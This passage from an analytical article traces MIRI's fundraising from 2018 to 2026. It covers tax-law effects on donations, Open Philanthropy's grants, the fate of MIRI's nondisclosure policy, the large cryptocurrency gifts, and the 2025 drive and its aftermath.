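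Economists at the University of Pennsylvania had forecast a larger effect. Taxgirl's *Charitable donation deductions plummet after tax reform* (2019) quoted their estimate that the law would reduce giving in 2018 by about $22 billion, or 5.1% of all giving and 9.6% of the giving that individuals report on their tax returns. The forecast is relative to what people would have given under the old law, so the smaller fall that Giving USA recorded does not refute it. If MIRI's donors had cut back by 9.6%, the 2018 drive would have lost about $64,000 in direct gifts, which is small compared with the fall of more than $1.5 million in the total from 2017 to 2018.

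The same rules applied in December 2019, so a steady reduction in giving would have lowered both totals. The law can help explain the gap between them only if it changed when people gave. Some donors may have put two years' gifts into 2018 and skipped 2019, which would fit the result. But the best time to give early was December 2017, while the lower standard deduction still applied. If the couple in the example had made their 2018 gift that month, they could have deducted all $10,000 of it, while giving on schedule would have saved them no tax. Donors who did this would have skipped the 2018 fundraiser and been ready to give again in 2019, but MIRI raised less in 2019.

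The number of MIRI donors fell by only ten from 2017 to 2018, which suggests that few people moved their gifts into 2017 and then gave nothing in 2018. However, the 2018 cryptocurrency match rewarded charities for attracting many small gifts, so new donors may have offset some who skipped the year. The larger fall in 2019 could include people who had given double the year before, but this is impossible to tell because MIRI counts all its anonymous donors as one person.

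Bunching also would not always have left a gap in MIRI's income. According to PBS's *How the tax overhaul contributed to a drop in charitable giving*, some wealthy households responded to the law by using donor-advised funds, which give the donor a tax deduction immediately and pay charities later. A supporter could fill one in 2018 and still send MIRI the usual amount each December. The law gave the largest donors little reason to skip a year, because a gift of $50,000 exceeds the standard deduction by itself, and it gave donors abroad no reason to do so. Bunching is most plausible for Americans who gave MIRI several thousand dollars a year, and MIRI did not publish how much that group gave in 2018 or 2019.

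### The remaining explanations

Of MIRI's three lesser explanations, diminishing returns has the best support, because Habryka said he had kept his grant small for that reason and Larks cited MIRI's large budget in both years. It is hard to separate from secrecy, though, since donors who cannot see the research cannot easily judge what another researcher would add. Ó Riain linked the move from earning to give into direct work to changing advice from 80,000 Hours, which helps people choose careers that do good. He gave no figures, and such a gradual change would be unlikely to cause a sudden drop in one year. MIRI's own advice to give sooner rather than later fits a weak 2019 somewhat better than the tax law does, because it gave donors no particular reason to prefer 2017, but MIRI did not say how many people had followed it.

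## Five winters without a drive, and the return in 2025

In February 2020, MIRI reported that it had missed its fundraising goal by $398,880. That month, Open Philanthropy awarded it $7,703,750, about nineteen times the shortfall. MIRI (2020) announced the grant, its largest to date, in April. Combined with about $1.06 million still to come from a 2019 grant, it gave MIRI $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of its expected budgets.

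The same announcement included a $300,000 grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half the $600,000 that MIRI had counted on when it estimated its reserves for the 2019 drive. The shortfall was nearly as large as the drop in the amount raised between the 2018 and 2019 drives.

### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI

Open Philanthropy explained the 2020 grant in a few sentences, without mentioning the nondisclosure policy. It said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that a committee had set the amount.

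Open Philanthropy's earlier write-ups were lukewarm about the research. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations, partly because it had trouble judging the technical quality of the work. In 2017 it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. It did so largely because a well-regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably, as it explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). The readers who commented on MIRI's review of the 2019 drive were therefore right that a published result had won over its biggest funder. Even then, most of the technical advice left Open Philanthropy sceptical, and it funded MIRI for a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable.

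According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the committee's members, who were staff and trusted outside advisers, read and discussed material submitted by grantees, then each voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. If half the members wanted to give a group $10 million and the other half nothing, the group would get $5 million, so sceptics could shrink a grant without blocking it. The committee had also set the size of the previous grant, which was $2,652,500 over two years according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). Open Philanthropy awarded it three months after MIRI announced its policy of not publishing research by default, and added to it in November 2019.

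Open Philanthropy set up the committee because it found it hard to understand its larger grantees well enough to hold them to account. It also warned that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated these groups more deeply than it had. This weakens Larks's suggestion that large donors could vouch for private research, since MIRI's largest donor was asking others not to read so much into its grants. Open Philanthropy did not say whether the committee had seen any of MIRI's unpublished work. MIRI's secrecy did not deter Open Philanthropy, which increased its support, but other donors could learn little from that about the quality of the unpublished work.

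### Why there was no drive in December 2020

MIRI (2020) said it was not holding a fundraiser that winter because its research was in transition and it preferred to make its case to donors once its plans were "more solid". It also cited the strong support it had already received: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which funds work on humanity's long-term survival, and about $1.1 million from other contributors.

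Those sums come to about $6.4 million. SFF had just awarded MIRI $563,000, which may already be part of the $903,000, so the year's support was at most about $6.9 million. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because the pandemic had led it to move staff out of Berkeley. MIRI was therefore comfortable but not quite covering its costs, and a drive as large as the last one would have been useful. This makes the first reason look at least as important as the second. The weak result of 2019 may also have made another drive look less worthwhile, though MIRI did not mention it.

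### The private research that "largely failed"

MIRI was in transition because Soares had lost confidence in its main private project, the search for an alternative to gradient descent. He wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved to new experiments. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory.

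Part of the reason for giving up was that Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. In 2018 he had defended secrecy partly by arguing that it would speed up research. The slow progress therefore counts against the policy, though not heavily, because nobody knows how quickly the same project would have moved in public. Secrecy may have slowed the work by depriving the researchers of outside criticism, a drawback Soares had predicted, but he did not blame it.

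The failure also doesn't prove that the donors who held back were right. Soares had called the work "blue sky" from the start, and a long shot may have been worth trying even though it failed. In December 2019, donors had no way to check his report of "steady progress". A year later he had changed his mind, and they had no better evidence for that judgment.

### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

In May 2021, two cryptocurrency donors gave MIRI almost $20 million, about 33 times what the 2019 drive had raised. The larger gift came from an anonymous investor who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, this donor sent 3,001 MKR, voting tokens for a cryptocurrency project called MakerDAO. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. It could spend up to $2.5 million of this per year from 2021 to 2024, and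 the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025.

Buterin unexpectedly sent MIRI 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, or about $4,170 each. At $130, a typical price for ether in December 2019, the same coins would have been worth about $137,000. Neither donor said whether the price had affected the timing. Two wealthy people were therefore willing to give despite the secrecy, but both had supported MIRI before the policy began, and Soares had already scaled back the secret project by the time they gave.

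The table compares these gifts and the second year of Open Philanthropy's support with MIRI's spending. The two sums of $4.38 million match by coincidence.

| | MKR money released | Other large sums | MIRI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.5 million | $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $4.38 million from Buterin | $6 million to $7.5 million, as forecast |
| 2022 | $2.5 million | | $5.4 million |
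| 2023 | $2.5 million | | between $5.4 million and $7.7 million |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | | $5.6 million, as forecast |
| 2025 | $5.59 million | | about $7.1 million |

The three sources add up to about $24.4 million, roughly three quarters or a little more of what MIRI spent over the five years. Reserves, investments and smaller gifts could have covered the rest. From 2019 to 2024, MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, with the peak in 2020. MIRI (2025) wrote that it "didn't need to run any fundraisers" for six years because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021.

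Another reason, according to MIRI (2024), was that it needed less money because it was doing less alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. It planned a fundraiser for December 2024 but dropped the plan when it found that it would end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had spent less than expected, and its investments had done well. None of this suggests that MIRI stopped holding fundraisers because donors had turned against it, but without a fundraiser for five winters, there was no test of what donors thought.

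### What became of the policy

The policy continued after the end of the project it had mainly protected. In December 2020, MIRI wrote that most of its other research was also nondisclosed-by-default, and that its published work was not representative of the whole. It still published a substantial amount, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and work by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one has considered.

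After that, MIRI gradually stopped depending on research it might want to keep secret. In its 2024 strategy update, it made policy and communications its top priorities because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. There is little reason to keep such work secret, since its purpose is to alert the public. The new priorities almost reversed Soares's 2018 view that MIRI should leave persuasion to others.

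Donors could still find MIRI hard to assess in 2024. *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update* (2024) was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. One reader there found it unusual that a year-end review contained "barely any details" of what MIRI had done that year. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed. Much of the year had gone into hiring and into long projects that MIRI had not yet announced, so the lack of detail had more to do with unfinished work than with dangerous ideas. The staff member thought it reasonable for donors to wait for the next year's appeal.

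By the end of 2025, MIRI had much more public work to show. Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and MIRI's governance researchers had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of such AI. MIRI still supported a small amount of its own alignment research.

### The 2025 drive

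MIRI opened its first drive in six years with a target of $6 million and a stretch target of $10 million. It wanted two years of spending in reserve, or $16 million at $8 million a year, and expected to finish 2025 with $10 million. SFF would match the first $1.6 million in donations, so donors would have to give $4.4 million for MIRI to reach the $6 million target. MIRI said it would receive SFF's money only to the extent that donors matched it. On those terms, a matched gift brought in money that MIRI would not otherwise have received, unlike under offers where the sponsor would have paid anyway.

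MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1,802,437 from donors and the full $1.6 million from SFF, for a total of $3,402,437, or 57% of the target. It also gives the total as $3,409,437, which is not the sum of those two amounts. Donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 after that, including $582,427 on the last day. MIRI linked the late donations to supporters wanting to secure the full match, though 31 December is also the last day to make a gift that can be claimed on that year's taxes.

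About 350 people gave, with MIRI again counting all anonymous donors as one. The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. The 195 new donors gave an average of about $3,500. MIRI did not say how many of the returning donors had given to the 2018 or 2019 drives, so its figures don't show whether people who had left over secrecy came back.

MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever. It was the largest by total raised, including matching funds, but not by the amount donors gave. The table subtracts the main matching funds from both totals.

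| | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $2,504,625 | $3,402,437 |
| Matching funds from the main sponsors | $300,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Everything else, including employers' money | $2,204,625 | $1,802,437 |

The figure in the last row is about $400,000 lower in 2025 than in 2017, before adjusting for inflation. Leaving out the $100,000 that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave in December 2017 narrows the gap but does not close it. Without two very large cryptocurrency gifts, the 2017 figure would have been about $1.1 million. MIRI did not publish its largest gifts for 2025, so it is unclear whether ordinary donors gave more than in 2017.

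The 2025 drive looks strong beside the two that followed the policy. Counting employers' money in each year, donors gave about $660,000 in 2018, $555,000 in 2019 and around three times as much in 2025. More visible work may have helped, but so may general alarm about AI, a far larger match and the six years supporters had gone without an appeal. MIRI added that cryptocurrency prices had been falling for much of the last quarter of 2025, which may have kept some donors away.

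### An argument about withholding work

MIRI also posted its 2025 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter asked for a list of what it had produced and spent over the past several years. The commenter understood that MIRI had kept most of its work private for fear of spreading dangerous information. They thought this might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money, but wrote that it "seems like a poor strategy for raising substantial public money". They suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still report the hours spent, the type of work and whether it was continuing.

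Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the commenter was giving secrecy too much weight. He said MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago" because of that fear, but that it published no complete list of outputs and budgets because it wanted to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one. It was therefore seeking donors who were happy to fund such experiments. Those who wanted to buy a specific, known product, he wrote, "should rightly send fewer of their dollars to MIRI".

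The commenter objected that other charities also changed direction often, but still told donors which projects had succeeded, which had failed and what the results implied for the next ones. Sabien then gave a personal view that the Agent Foundations work and the book had been clear successes, while the big research push had been the right bet but had failed, producing essentially nothing.

This exchange separates MIRI's rule against releasing research from its reluctance to account for money in a form that outsiders can check. A donor in 2019 would have encountered both at once, but MIRI could drop the rule and keep the reluctance. Sabien did not say whether the rule was still in force. The account was one employee's view of MIRI, six years after the drive that fell short.

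### The gifts of 2026

Missing the target mattered less than MIRI had expected. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the drive, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The two gifts were almost four times the size of the drive, and MIRI said that all the new money had roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz had supported MIRI before. Good Ventures, the foundation he started with his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020). His money had helped pay for both MIRI's private research and its public campaign.

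MIRI's staff wrote in *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, that the donations would allow "bigger, bolder plans". They had started a daily news service on AI, and their governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence and planned a film in cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed the spending on communications but complained that the advertisement neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it was dangerous.

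As of 3 December 2026, MIRI had not announced a year-end drive in its latest posts. It could still open one that month, but it needed the money far less than it had a year earlier.
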